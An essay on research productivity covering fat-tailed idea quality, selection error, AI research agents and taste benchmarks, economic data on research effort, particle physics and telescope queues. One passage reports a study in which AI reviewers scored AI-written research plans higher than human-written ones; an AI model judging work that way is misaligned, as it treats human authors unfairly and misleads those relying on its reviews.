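A fat-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a normal one. If the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x falls in proportion to x^−α, the quality of the best of N ideas grows in proportion to N^(1/α). A hundredfold increase in ideas then makes the best one 4.6 times better at α = 3 and ten times better at α = 2. Having many researchers is therefore worth much more in a field where idea quality is fat-tailed, provided that testing can identify the rare outlier.

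Fat tails also change how to design the tests. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studies companies that test website changes on random groups of users. Users are scarce, so a company must choose between a few large tests and many small ones. The random error of a test on n users shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and a small test can reveal only effects well above its error. In a fat-tailed field, the value found by a small test grows as n^((α − 1)/2).

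At α = 2, a test's value grows as √n, where n is its number of users. Splitting the users between two ideas therefore yields about 1.4 times as much in total, because each half-size test keeps about 71% of the value. At α = 5, value grows as n², and the same split halves the total. A company should test all its ideas in small experiments if α is below 3, but a company with few users should concentrate on a few ideas if α is above 3. This result holds for small tests of ideas that do more harm than good on average.

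Azevedo and colleagues used about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine to estimate α at between 1 and 2. Bing's average test, on about 20 million users, was therefore too large. Dropping the internal review that chose which ideas to test would have allowed 20 percent more tests. Bing's engineers had already found that they were bad at predicting which ideas would work, so their review was a proxy with low validity and probably rejected some of the outliers.

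Occasional faults in an experiment can also look like fat tails, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to other fields. In AI research, a few ideas, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, account for a large part of the progress, which suggests a fat tail. But unlike a small website test, a small training run can give a wrong answer about the large run that no amount of repetition would reveal.

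### Selecting errors

Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are all worth zero. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

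The proxy overstates the winner's lead by more when there are more ideas to choose from. If an unbiased proxy has a validity of 0.4 because of random error, the winner among ten ideas appears to be 3.8 standard deviations better than average but is really 0.6 better. Among a thousand ideas, the winner appears to be 8.1 better but is really 1.3 better. In both cases only 16 percent of the apparent lead, the square of the validity, is real. The winner is still the best choice, so screening more ideas helps, but a field that announces proxy scores will report larger and larger gains that shrink when someone runs the full test.

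Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate towards the value expected before the test, and moves noisier estimates further. If all the estimates are equally noisy, this corrects them without changing which idea ranks first. Otherwise the winner can change, because an idea with a good, precise estimate may now rank above one whose estimate was higher but noisier.

The situation is worse if the errors have fatter tails than the quality of the ideas. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution but the proxy occasionally gives a wildly wrong score. As N grows, the top-scoring idea is more and more likely to be one of these mistakes, so past some point its expected quality falls back towards the average.

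*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Meta that enters data-science competitions, generates many variants of a solution and builds on those that score best. When the agent measured its own progress on data splits it chose, results peaked early and then got worse. Some variants won because of a lucky split, and in some runs a bug in the scoring code produced a perfect score, which ended further progress.

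Hambardzumyan and colleagues then scored every variant on the same hidden data. The change added 13 points to the agent's average percentile among human competitors after 24 hours and 18 points after 72. Earlier researchers had blamed the decline in performance on overfitting, meaning that agents had in effect memorised the data they used for checking. But with the shared data, performance kept improving even when the team picked the final solution using the data that had guided the search. Noise in the scores explains the earlier decline better, though the team doesn't rule out overfitting when agents get more computing.

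### Small runs before large ones

The usual proxy test in AI research is a smaller or shorter training run. The simplest justification for it is scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a language model's error to its size, its data and the computing used to train it. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) also describes methods that predict the rest of a training run from its first part, and one that uses a small model to choose the mixture of training data for a large one. The factor x in Whitfill and Wu's model, which measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs, depends on how valid such proxies are.

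Cheaper pilot runs usually predict full-run results less well. A company that switches from pilots costing a hundredth of a full run to pilots costing a thousandth can screen a thousand ideas on the same budget as a hundred. The switch helps only if validity falls by less than 23 percent, for example from 0.6 to no lower than 0.46. It also requires enough researchers to supply and code the extra nine hundred ideas.

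Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured how much screening helps an AI research agent with 24 hours on one chip. At each step the agent proposed 15 candidate solutions and ran only one. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, choosing at random gave a score of 0.684. Letting a language model choose by reading the plans and code raised the score to 0.711, and adding five-minute pilot runs raised it to 0.729. A hypothetical agent that ran all 15 candidates, with only one run counted against its 24 hours, reached 0.748. Both screening methods matched the random agent's final score in about 15 hours.

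In a separate test, leading models read the code of paired past solutions and picked the better one about two thirds of the time. Five-minute pilots raised this to 78.5 percent and four-hour pilots to 84 percent. If scores follow a normal distribution, these rates correspond to validities of about 0.5, 0.78 and 0.88, though the true figures are lower because Foster and colleagues left out near-ties. The best-of-N formula then predicts that reading alone should capture 50 percent of the gain from perfect selection, and five-minute pilots 78 percent. The agent captured 42 and 70 percent. This agreement is closer than one should expect, since the paired test used other tasks and a stronger model, and the pilots took up some of the agent's time.

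Pilots run on all of the data predicted much better than pilots run on a sample of it. Pilots also predicted badly when they left out the learning-rate schedule or simplified the way a solution varied its training data, because the solutions often depended on those details.

### Research taste

AI researchers call the skill of choosing well research taste. *rTaste* (2026) defines it as judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the outcome. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste (picking the problem) from tactical taste (picking the way to solve it). Much of taste is predictive validity, or how well a researcher's own judgement predicts outcomes when used as a proxy test that needs no experiments. Taste also includes learning the right lesson from a result.

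*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the tactical part as a multiplier on computing. If a researcher reaches an expert's score with half the expert's experiment time, the multiplier is 2. AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight research problems, with 40 hours on one chip for each attempt. A separate AI system did all the coding, so only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best human attempt on each problem, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

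When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used computing about 1.4 times as efficiently, though the difference could be chance. The model also began writing down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop a run. Models are also getting better at predicting results. Their accuracy is now about halfway between that of naively guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the limit set by random variation between runs.

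The models were worse than the experts at guarding against lucky results. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. The models also added little to the pool of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 model solutions they classified, or in the human solutions.

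All these problems came with a fast and accurate score, which frontier research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop is not statistically significant. The models built their own tests instead. An older model, Opus 4.5, mostly built its tests from its own training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly.

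## Long-run data on research effort and research productivity

The growth models and the selection formulas both predict that if a field's researchers multiply but its tests do not, progress will grow far more slowly than the number of researchers. This happened in most of the fields economists have measured. But it would also have happened if tests had been plentiful and good ideas had run short, and the usual data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

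In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compiled the best-known data. Their 2017 working paper contains the full method. They calculate a field's research productivity by dividing its growth rate by its number of "effective researchers".

Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, meaning that a fixed number of researchers can raise incomes or crop yields by the same percentage every year. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption by calculating research productivity in several fields.

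### What an effective researcher is

For most of their cases, they had figures for research spending but not for headcount, so they divided the spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. A company that spends $200 million in a year when that average is $50,000 has 4,000 effective researchers, however many people it employs.

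Correcting research spending only for inflation would make research effort seem to grow whenever the country got richer, even with the same people doing the same work. Dividing spending by a wage avoids this. It also adjusts for talent, since a less able researcher usually earns less and so adds less to the total.

Since 1971 the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or grown about 35 percent a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned chips. Research effort in 2014 was 18 times what it had been in 1971. With effort in 1971 set to 1, research productivity, which is growth divided by effort, was 35 in 1971 and 35/18, or 1.9, in 2014. It fell by nearly 7 percent a year, halving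 about every ten years.

The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. For the whole industry, it is 8 under the narrowest definition and 26 under the broadest. Counting only Intel gives 347, because Intel was a new company in 1971 and did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research. Any series that misses early research will exaggerate the decline in research productivity, a risk that Bloom and colleagues acknowledge.

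### Results across fields

The table gives the change in each field from the start of the period to the end. The progress column can be calculated from the other two.

| Field | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Yearly progress multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23 | 0.6 | 41 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 1.0 | 18 |
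| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 1.3 | 19 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Cancer (effort in clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Heart disease (effort in clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 | 1.0 | 25 |

For the whole economy, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. The measure of research effort is investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research but also includes software, books, music and films. If research productivity keeps falling at the same rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing as fast as before.

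The decline is nearly universal, but its size is much less certain. The crop figures above count only research on better seeds. With research on pesticides and other crop protection included, effort on corn rose 5-fold instead of 23-fold, and productivity fell 12-fold instead of 52-fold. For cotton, productivity rose under the wider definition. Bloom and colleagues also followed 469 listed companies over three decades and found that sales growth per effective researcher fell about ninefold. That evidence is weaker, because sales rise and fall for many reasons besides research, and the main sample left out decades in which a company's sales shrank.

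Research productivity may fall steeply in a field only because effort grew unusually fast, not because the field is unusually hard. To compare fields, Bloom and colleagues divided the yearly fall in productivity by the yearly growth of what researchers were improving. For chips, that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the economy it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3, and for corn it is between 4 and 8. With no penalty for parallel work, this ratio equals 1 − φ in the growth equation, so φ is about 0.8 for chips. Each percentage point of progress in chips therefore made the next only slightly harder, and productivity fell as far as it did because demand for better chips kept drawing in researchers.

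### Progress per clinical trial

For the cancer and heart disease rows, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by counting scientific publications about each disease, because they couldn't easily break medical research spending down by disease. A stricter version counts only publications that reported clinical trials. Progress is the years of life people gain when the disease kills fewer of them.

The stricter version counts clinical trials, so it measures progress per experiment, which no other series here does. In 1985 each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and in 2006 with just over one. For breast cancer the figure fell from about 16 to less than one. Over the full period, cancer publications of all kinds grew 3.5-fold while trials grew 14-fold, so a simple shortage of trials can't explain the decline.

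That is some evidence that ideas got harder to find in cancer research, but the measure is crude. It counts a trial with 50 patients the same as one with 5,000. The cancer death rates come from survival in the five years after diagnosis, which earlier diagnosis can lengthen even when treatment is no better. And progress per trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell, so a study that began in 1985 would show a much worse trend than one that ended that year. The drug industry's own record, known as Eroom's law, allows a closer look at trials.

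### One number for people and equipment

Outside the medical rows, the data have a more serious weakness for studying scarce experiments. Dividing all research spending by a wage counts money spent on machines and materials as if it had paid for more researchers. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, and it does little harm to their own analysis. They wanted to know whether a constant amount of research, measured in people, can sustain constant growth, and it evidently can't.

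In two invented histories of the chip industry, companies always spend half their research money on staff and half on tests, and their research spending rises 18-fold relative to wages.

In one history, the price of a test also rises 18-fold relative to wages. Companies end up with 18 times as many staff but run the same number of tests as in 1971, and each test yields as much progress as it did then. In the other, the price of a test rises only as fast as wages, so companies run 18 times as many tests and each yields an eighteenth of the progress. Cheaper tests would have greatly sped up progress in the first history, while in the second, ideas really did get harder to find. Both histories would produce the same row in the table because spending, wages and chip density are identical.

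The number that merges skilled people and tests understates the growth in experimental capacity where tests have become cheaper relative to people, as computing has, and overstates it where they have become more expensive. Economists have begun to separate the two inputs. Growiec and colleagues (2022) and Ekerdt (2024) treat research staff and research equipment as complements, and in their accounts a decline in equipment, which amounts to a shortage of tests, makes ideas harder to find.

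### Objections to the interpretation

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, objects to the definition of productivity. He does so in *Draft for comment*, an essay on how readers outside economics have misread Bloom and colleagues. A company might double its annual sales to $5 million with five salespeople, then double them again the next year to $10 million with ten. Growth per salesperson would halve, because the same percentage growth is divided by twice as many people. But each would still sell $1 million a year, and nobody would call them less productive.

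The same arithmetic applies to chips. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. Although research effort rose 18-fold, an effective researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept this point and write that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are the sensible unit for economic growth, but whether they suit a particular field depends on what people want from it.

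Crawford's main complaint is that readers take the paper to predict stagnation. In the paper's model, growth continues as long as research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If rising difficulty were the only force, progress should have been fastest in prehistory, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He thinks easy discoveries running out probably explains a significant part of the fall in research productivity, but that nobody knows how much. He adds that a delay anywhere between the laboratory and the customer will also lower research productivity.

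This problem is acute for total factor productivity. Alexey Guzey, another writer on science and progress, has argued that nobody should use it to measure innovation. A reader of Crawford's essay cited Venezuela, where total factor productivity fell sharply although the country hadn't lost any ideas. The chip and crop data avoid the worst of this problem because they count transistors and bushels. But Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* points out that even crop yields would stagnate if farmers didn't buy the better seeds that plant breeders kept producing.

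#### Patents as a direct measure of ideas

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested this possibility by studying separately how research inputs relate to patents and how patents relate to growth. Their data matched patents to every private American firm with employees from 1977 to 2021.

On the first link, Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar of research spending rose. Asterisk reports that they have risen about 50 percent since 1977 for the average firm, though with enough variation that the increase may not be real, and that "breakthrough" patents per dollar tripled. A breakthrough patent's text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it. Among listed companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues had studied, Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar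 fell. But citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose even in that group, and listed companies hold a shrinking share of American patents.

They also estimated how a firm's patents change with its own research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its spending could expect about 20 percent more patents. By the mid-2010s the figure was about 39 percent, whereas one would expect it to fall if ideas were getting harder to find. Both figures are far below 100 percent, so the returns to extra research within a firm still diminish steeply. These are correlations, and a firm may spend more on research because it already has promising ideas.

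Some of the estimates use the payroll of research laboratories and similar workplaces instead of research spending, which comes closer to measuring labour alone. These results were also mostly flat or rising. They still don't show what extra researchers achieve with the same equipment, because a firm that hires more scientists usually buys more equipment for them.

The second link, between patents and growth, also held steady or strengthened. The growth that patents don't account for declined. Asterisk attributes this to less productive firms gaining ground on more productive ones in the market, and notes that the stock market now values the average new patent less. Fort and colleagues are more cautious about the cause, and suggest that firms may benefit less than they used to from other firms' ideas.

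The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues measure patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. A firm's growth tracks the percentage growth of its stock of patents, so a firm with a large stock needs more new patents each year than a firm with a small one to grow at the same rate. Patents per dollar can therefore hold steady while growth per dollar falls. Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues say, and firms may now patent things they once didn't bother to patent.

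The choice between the two readings matters for AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is simply more and better researchers, which AI could supply, whereas Fort's results point to constraints elsewhere. Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at this think tank. The first claim depends on why research productivity fell. Extra researchers are the remedy if ideas got harder to find, but much less so if each test got more expensive. Bloom's data are consistent with either explanation.

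### Larger fields and slower turnover

A field can also run short of people to read and judge its results. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs of this in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. The Web of Science database sorts these papers into 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by its number of papers published per year.

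The ranking of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. In electrical engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000.

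Chu and Evans propose that readers with too much to read fall back on papers they already know and judge new work by its relation to those. They also propose that new ideas interrupt each other's spread, so none goes far enough for the whole field to notice. Under either mechanism, adding researchers makes the shortage of attention worse.

They also scored papers for disruptiveness. A paper is disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, and highly disruptive if its score is in the top 5 percent. The last column is the estimated share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the size of the field.

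| Papers a year in the field | Disruptive | Highly disruptive | Number highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The share of highly disruptive papers falls sharply as more papers are published, but their number still grows. The first tenfold increase in papers goes with about four times as many highly disruptive ones, and the second with less than twice as many. That looks more like steeply diminishing returns than the standstill that the paper's warnings about stagnation might suggest.

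Citations are a poor measure of progress. Chu and Evans themselves give the example of the most-cited article in molecular biology, a 1976 paper on measuring small quantities of protein. It has held first place since 1982, even though the field has changed enormously. Chu and Evans's evidence is also correlational, and older fields tend to be larger. They found an effect of size beyond that of time, but can't rule out that a field first settles on a fruitful set of ideas and then grows because of them.

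Park, Leahey and Funk made the better-known claim, in *Nature* in 2023, that science as a whole has become less disruptive over time. *Pandora's Box* (2023), a column in a psychiatry journal, reports that they used 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that faulty records produce much of the decline. If the database lacks a paper's reference list, it can't show later papers citing the work that paper built on, so the paper gets the highest possible disruption score as soon as someone cites it. These gaps are more common among older papers. Park and co-authors replied that a decline remains after they allow for the gaps. The same fault could inflate Chu and Evans's disruption scores for small fields, because many of these are early years of fields that later grew. Their findings on citation shares and on the ranking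 of leading papers don't rely on those scores.

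## Fields with rationed machines, from particle accelerators to telescopes

Particle physics comes close to having plentiful researchers and scarce experiments, a case that spending data can't isolate. Since the 1970s, its author lists have grown from dozens of names to thousands, while the number of machines that can reach the highest energies has shrunk to one. Astronomers share more machines, but they request many times more observing time than the best telescopes can provide. Both fields have kept good records of how they dealt with the shortage.

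### Fewer accelerators, larger teams

An accelerator speeds up particles such as protons and makes them collide. The energy of a collision can turn into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy, so physicists search for them with the most powerful machine they can build. From the 1950s to the 1970s, laboratories in the United States, Western Europe and the Soviet Union competed to have the most powerful accelerator. Since the end of 2009, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that belongs to the European laboratory CERN, has reached energies that no other machine can.

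Colliders set new energy records less often as they became more expensive. CERN opened its first proton collider in 1971 and a higher-energy one in 1981, and the Tevatron, near Chicago, surpassed it in 1985. The LHC set the next record 24 years later, in 2009. Under CERN's current plans, the one after that would come in the 2070s.

The 24-year gap would have been shorter if the United States had finished the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre ring in Texas with nearly three times the LHC's design energy. It was due to start around the end of the 1990s, but Congress cancelled it in October 1993, when the estimated cost had risen to about $11 billion and the government had spent about $2 billion. Many American physicists then joined the LHC's experiments, so two communities that might each have had a machine shared one.

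The CERN paper that announced a new kind of neutrino reaction in 1973 had 55 authors. One of the two papers announcing the W boson in 1983 had more than a hundred, the 1995 papers on the top quark had about 400 each, and one of the two 2012 papers on the Higgs boson had nearly 3,000. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the LHC, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors. These counts are a better guide to how many people depend on one machine than to the labour behind any single paper, which they overstate. A collaboration lists everyone who helped to build or run the detector, not only those who did the analysis.

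But counting machines understates the field's experimental capacity. In *Machine learning at the energy and intensity frontiers of particle physics*, a 2018 review in *Nature*, Radovic, Williams and colleagues compare LHCb, another LHC experiment, with the Big European Bubble Chamber, a 1970s detector in which particles left trails of bubbles in a liquid. LHCb analyses as many collisions every six seconds as the chamber recorded in 11 years. Ordinary collisions are therefore abundant, but physicists lack collisions at higher energies and enough of the rare kinds at the energies they have. Only one in every few billion proton collisions produces a Higgs boson.

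### Papers, discoveries and precision

The Large Hadron Collider experiments had published about 2,000 journal articles by 2018. The field looks like it is flourishing by that measure, but how productive its researchers have been depends on what one counts.

Discoveries of fundamental particles have slowed. Between 1974 and 1995 physicists found the charm, bottom and top quarks, the tau, the gluon, and the W and Z bosons. In the three decades since, they have found only the tau neutrino, in 2000, and the Higgs boson, in 2012. More machines might not have found more. The standard model, the theory that describes the known particles, predicted most of these discoveries, and the Higgs boson was the last of its predicted particles to be found. Undiscovered particles may lie just beyond the LHC's reach or far beyond it, or there may be none, and physicists can't tell which without more energy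 or much more precise measurements.

Precision has improved steadily. The 2015 paper with 5,000 authors reported the mass of the Higgs boson to within 0.2 percent. CMS and LHCb also measured how often the B<sub>s</sub> particle decays into two muons. The standard model predicts that this happens three times in a billion decays, and the measured rate agrees, with an uncertainty of about 25 percent. Some supersymmetric theories, which give each known particle an undiscovered partner, predict a rate about ten times higher. The measurement counts heavily against those theories, and it did not require a more powerful machine.

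Extra labour helps most with measurements like this, because a better analysis of the same collisions makes the result more precise.

### How much data better analysis can replace

Radovic and colleagues directly measured how far better analysis can substitute for more experiments in research on the Higgs boson. They took five analyses by ATLAS and CMS whose teams had reported results both with and without machine learning, and calculated how much more data the teams would have needed to do equally well without it.

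Most collisions that seem to have produced a Higgs boson did not, and physicists call these lookalikes background. They search for a small excess of events above the background and measure it in standard deviations of the background's expected random variation. Doubling the data doubles the excess but increases the random variation only by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two. The sensitivity of a search, meaning the number of standard deviations expected if the particle exists, therefore grows with the square root of the amount of data.

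In the CMS search for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons, the sensitivity was 2.2 without machine learning and 2.7 with it. The ratio is 1.23 and its square is 1.51, so CMS would have needed 51 percent more data to reach the same sensitivity without machine learning. The same calculation reproduces the other four figures.

| Decay of the Higgs boson | Experiment and data | Sensitivity without machine learning | Sensitivity with it | Extra data needed without it |
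|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photons | CMS, 2011–12 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 51% |
| Two tau particles | ATLAS, 2011–12 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 85% |
| Two beauty quarks | ATLAS, 2011–12 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 73% |
| Two beauty quarks | ATLAS, 2015–16 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 15% |
| Two beauty quarks | CMS, 2011–12 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 125% |

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at 5 standard deviations. With a sensitivity of 2.2 standard deviations, the two-photon search alone would have needed 5.2 times as much data to reach that threshold. The better analysis raised the sensitivity to 2.7, which cut the requirement by about a third, to 3.4 times as much data. In the end, CMS reached 5 by combining several kinds of decay.

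The gains are large for a field where another year of data means another year of running the LHC, but they are one-off. They came from replacing selection rules that physicists had written by hand with machine-learning methods, mostly boosted decision trees, which combine many simple yes-or-no rules. Any set of recorded collisions contains a limited amount of information, and once an algorithm extracts nearly all of it, further work on the analysis adds almost nothing. The CES formula gives the same ceiling when labour grows and experiments stay fixed.

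The figures cover only teams that published both versions, and Radovic and colleagues note that newer analyses report only the machine-learning result, so nobody can extend the table. The figures also leave out the labour and computing that went into the new methods, so they can't be used to derive an elasticity of substitution. The improvements in sensitivity are smaller than the percentages of extra data suggest. The 125 percent figure corresponds to a 50 percent improvement in sensitivity, and the 15 percent figure, the weakest case, corresponds to 7 percent.

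Larger gains came from improving the choice of which collisions to record. ATLAS and CMS keep only about one collision in 100,000 and permanently discard the rest because they couldn't store them. Machine-learning algorithms classify 70 percent of the data that LHCb keeps. One LHCb search for a dark-matter counterpart of the photon used only data from 2016. Radovic and colleagues say that reaching the same sensitivity without machine learning would have taken ten years of data. Better analysis of the B<sub>s</sub> decay had about the same effect as collecting four times as much data.

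Particle physics is also unusually well suited to training algorithms on simulated data. The standard model predicts the background accurately, so physicists can simulate collisions, label each one correctly, train algorithms on them, and then test the algorithms on well-understood real reactions. Few fields have a theory accurate enough to generate training data. But a feature that the simulation gets wrong could lead to a false discovery, and a simulation based on known physics can't reveal anything that known physics leaves out.

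Machine learning has become routine in particle physics. The Particle Data Group (2026), the international collaboration that compiles the measured properties of particles, now includes a long chapter on it in its reference review.

### The queue for telescopes

Unlike particle physicists, who can improve their sensitivity by sifting billions of collisions, most astronomers need a telescope pointed at their target. Observatories measure the competition by the oversubscription factor, the time requested divided by the time available. *How to access astronomical observation facilities?* (De Becker, 2026), a guide for astronomers writing their first proposals, collects these factors for a range of telescopes. They mostly fall between 1.5 and 5 for large optical telescopes on the ground, and between 4 and 12 for the leading space telescopes. The Webb telescope's factor has since moved outside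 that range.

Hubble's most recent call for proposals closed in April 2026 with 884 proposals requesting 20,487 orbits, about 7.5 times the number available (Hamanowicz, *HST Cycle 34*, 2026). In the same month, the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a group of radio dishes in Chile, received 1,843 proposals requesting more than 37,000 hours on its main array, both records (ALMA, 2026). European astronomers requested 10.2 times the ALMA time available to them, also a record, according to the European Southern Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026). The observatory's own optical telescopes in Chile are less oversubscribed.

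| Telescope | Deadline | Proposals | Requested time ÷ available time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | October 2026 | 3,639 | 18 |
| Hubble | April 2026 | 884 | 7.5 |
| ALMA | April 2026 | 1,843 | 10.2 (European share) |
| ESO, fast-track call | June 2026 | 244 | 4.3 |

Synchrotrons, ring-shaped accelerators that produce intense X-rays for studying materials and proteins, ration their beam time in a similar way. Their queues are usually shorter, with researchers requesting perhaps two or three times the available time. One ring feeds dozens of experimental stations at once, and a laboratory can often add another station. A telescope, by contrast, points in one direction at a time, and a second one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. De Becker gives about $400 million for the pair of Keck telescopes in Hawaii and $800 million for ALMA, in 2019 prices, plus annual running costs of several percent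 of those amounts.

De Becker, an experienced astronomer, estimates that 80 to 90 percent of proposals are good or very good, with a few percent weak and a few percent excellent. This is his judgement, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, most of the observations in the queue are worth making and astronomy really is short of tests. The oversubscription factor still overstates the shortage, because teams improve their rejected proposals and resubmit them the next year. Observatories also have little reason to play the factor down, because a high one helps them argue for money to run the telescope or build new instruments.

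### Whether AI lengthens the queue

Each telescope proposal takes weeks to write, so an astronomer who expects a low chance of success will stop writing them at some point. If AI makes proposals quicker to write, their number can grow even though nobody has more or better ideas. At first sight, demand for the James Webb Space Telescope fits this explanation. Its first call drew 1,173 proposals, according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*, and the latest drew three times as many.

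The timing fits less well. The number of proposals rose from 1,931 to 2,377, then to 2,930 and then to 3,639, an increase of 23 or 24 percent each time, even though AI systems improved greatly between 2024 and 2026. Only growth in the hours astronomers requested sped up, from 30 percent in the 2025 round, which reached 101,751 hours according to STScI's *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025), to 36 percent in the next round.

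The same institute runs the calls for Hubble and Webb, and many of the same astronomers apply to both. Hubble received only about 50 more proposals in 2026 than in the previous year, a rise of 6 percent. If easier proposal writing were the main cause of Webb's growth, Hubble should have had a surge too. Webb's growth probably owes more to astronomers who are still learning what a new telescope can do. In the 2026 selection, 46 percent of the successful lead investigators had never led a Webb programme before.

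Telescope demand figures are easy to misread when the period a call covers changes. ESO (2025) reported that proposals had risen by about 40 percent and that the time requested had roughly doubled. But according to ESO's *Paranal Observatory Statistics*, this was its first call to cover a whole year instead of six months, so the time requested per month was roughly unchanged. The fast-track call that followed drew requests for 4.3 times the available time, a ratio ESO (2026) describes as comparable to the yearly call's.

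Astronomers are using AI to write. Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat surveyed users of ESO's telescopes and received 827 responses. Between 20 and 30 percent used language models when preparing proposals, and about 3 percent when reviewing them. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, searched 207,111 astronomy papers for vocabulary typical of language models. More than half of the recent papers contain it, though only 0.81 percent of those from 2025 disclose using a model. The exact share depends on how often these words would appear today if nobody used AI, which Saad and Ting modelled under three different assumptions. Neither study examined whether the same astronomers now submit more.

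Reviewers probably would not filter out a flood of AI-written proposals. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had a person and three AI models from mid-2025 each write one-page plans for the same eight research projects. Four human reviewers, who weren't told who had written each plan, rated the human and AI plans similarly, though they identified the AI-written ones every time. Two newer AI models acting as reviewers scored the AI-written plans about one point higher than the human-written ones on a five-point scale. The test was small, with 32 plans, but it suggests that observatories using AI reviewers to handle a growing number of proposals could end up favoring AI-written ones.

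In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results from the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee, where scientists use beams of neutrons to study materials. Language models ranked past proposals for three instruments, and the correlation between their rankings and those of the human reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. The models were no worse than the reviewers at identifying proposals that led to strong publications, and they cost less than a hundredth as much. People presumably wrote most of those proposals without AI, so the study was unlikely to reveal the bias that Liu and colleagues found.

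#### What a longer queue is worth

The selection formula from the section on statistics gives a rough estimate of how much the extra proposals improve the accepted programmes. Suppose the reviewers' scores correlate with the proposals' true quality at 0.4. If the observatory accepts the best-scoring ninth of the proposals, their average quality is 0.68 standard deviations above the mean, and if it accepts the best-scoring eighteenth, the average is 0.81. Doubling the queue, as happened at Webb between 2024 and 2026, therefore improves the accepted programmes by about 0.13 standard deviations, provided the added proposals are as good as the old ones. Reviewers could get the same gain from the shorter queue by raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.47.

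Reviewing proposals well gets harder as their number grows. About 600 astronomers reviewed the 2,377 Webb telescope proposals in the 2024 round, and about 550 reviewed the 2,855 valid proposals in the next. De Becker says that when nearly all proposals are good, reviewers tend to look for reasons to reject one.

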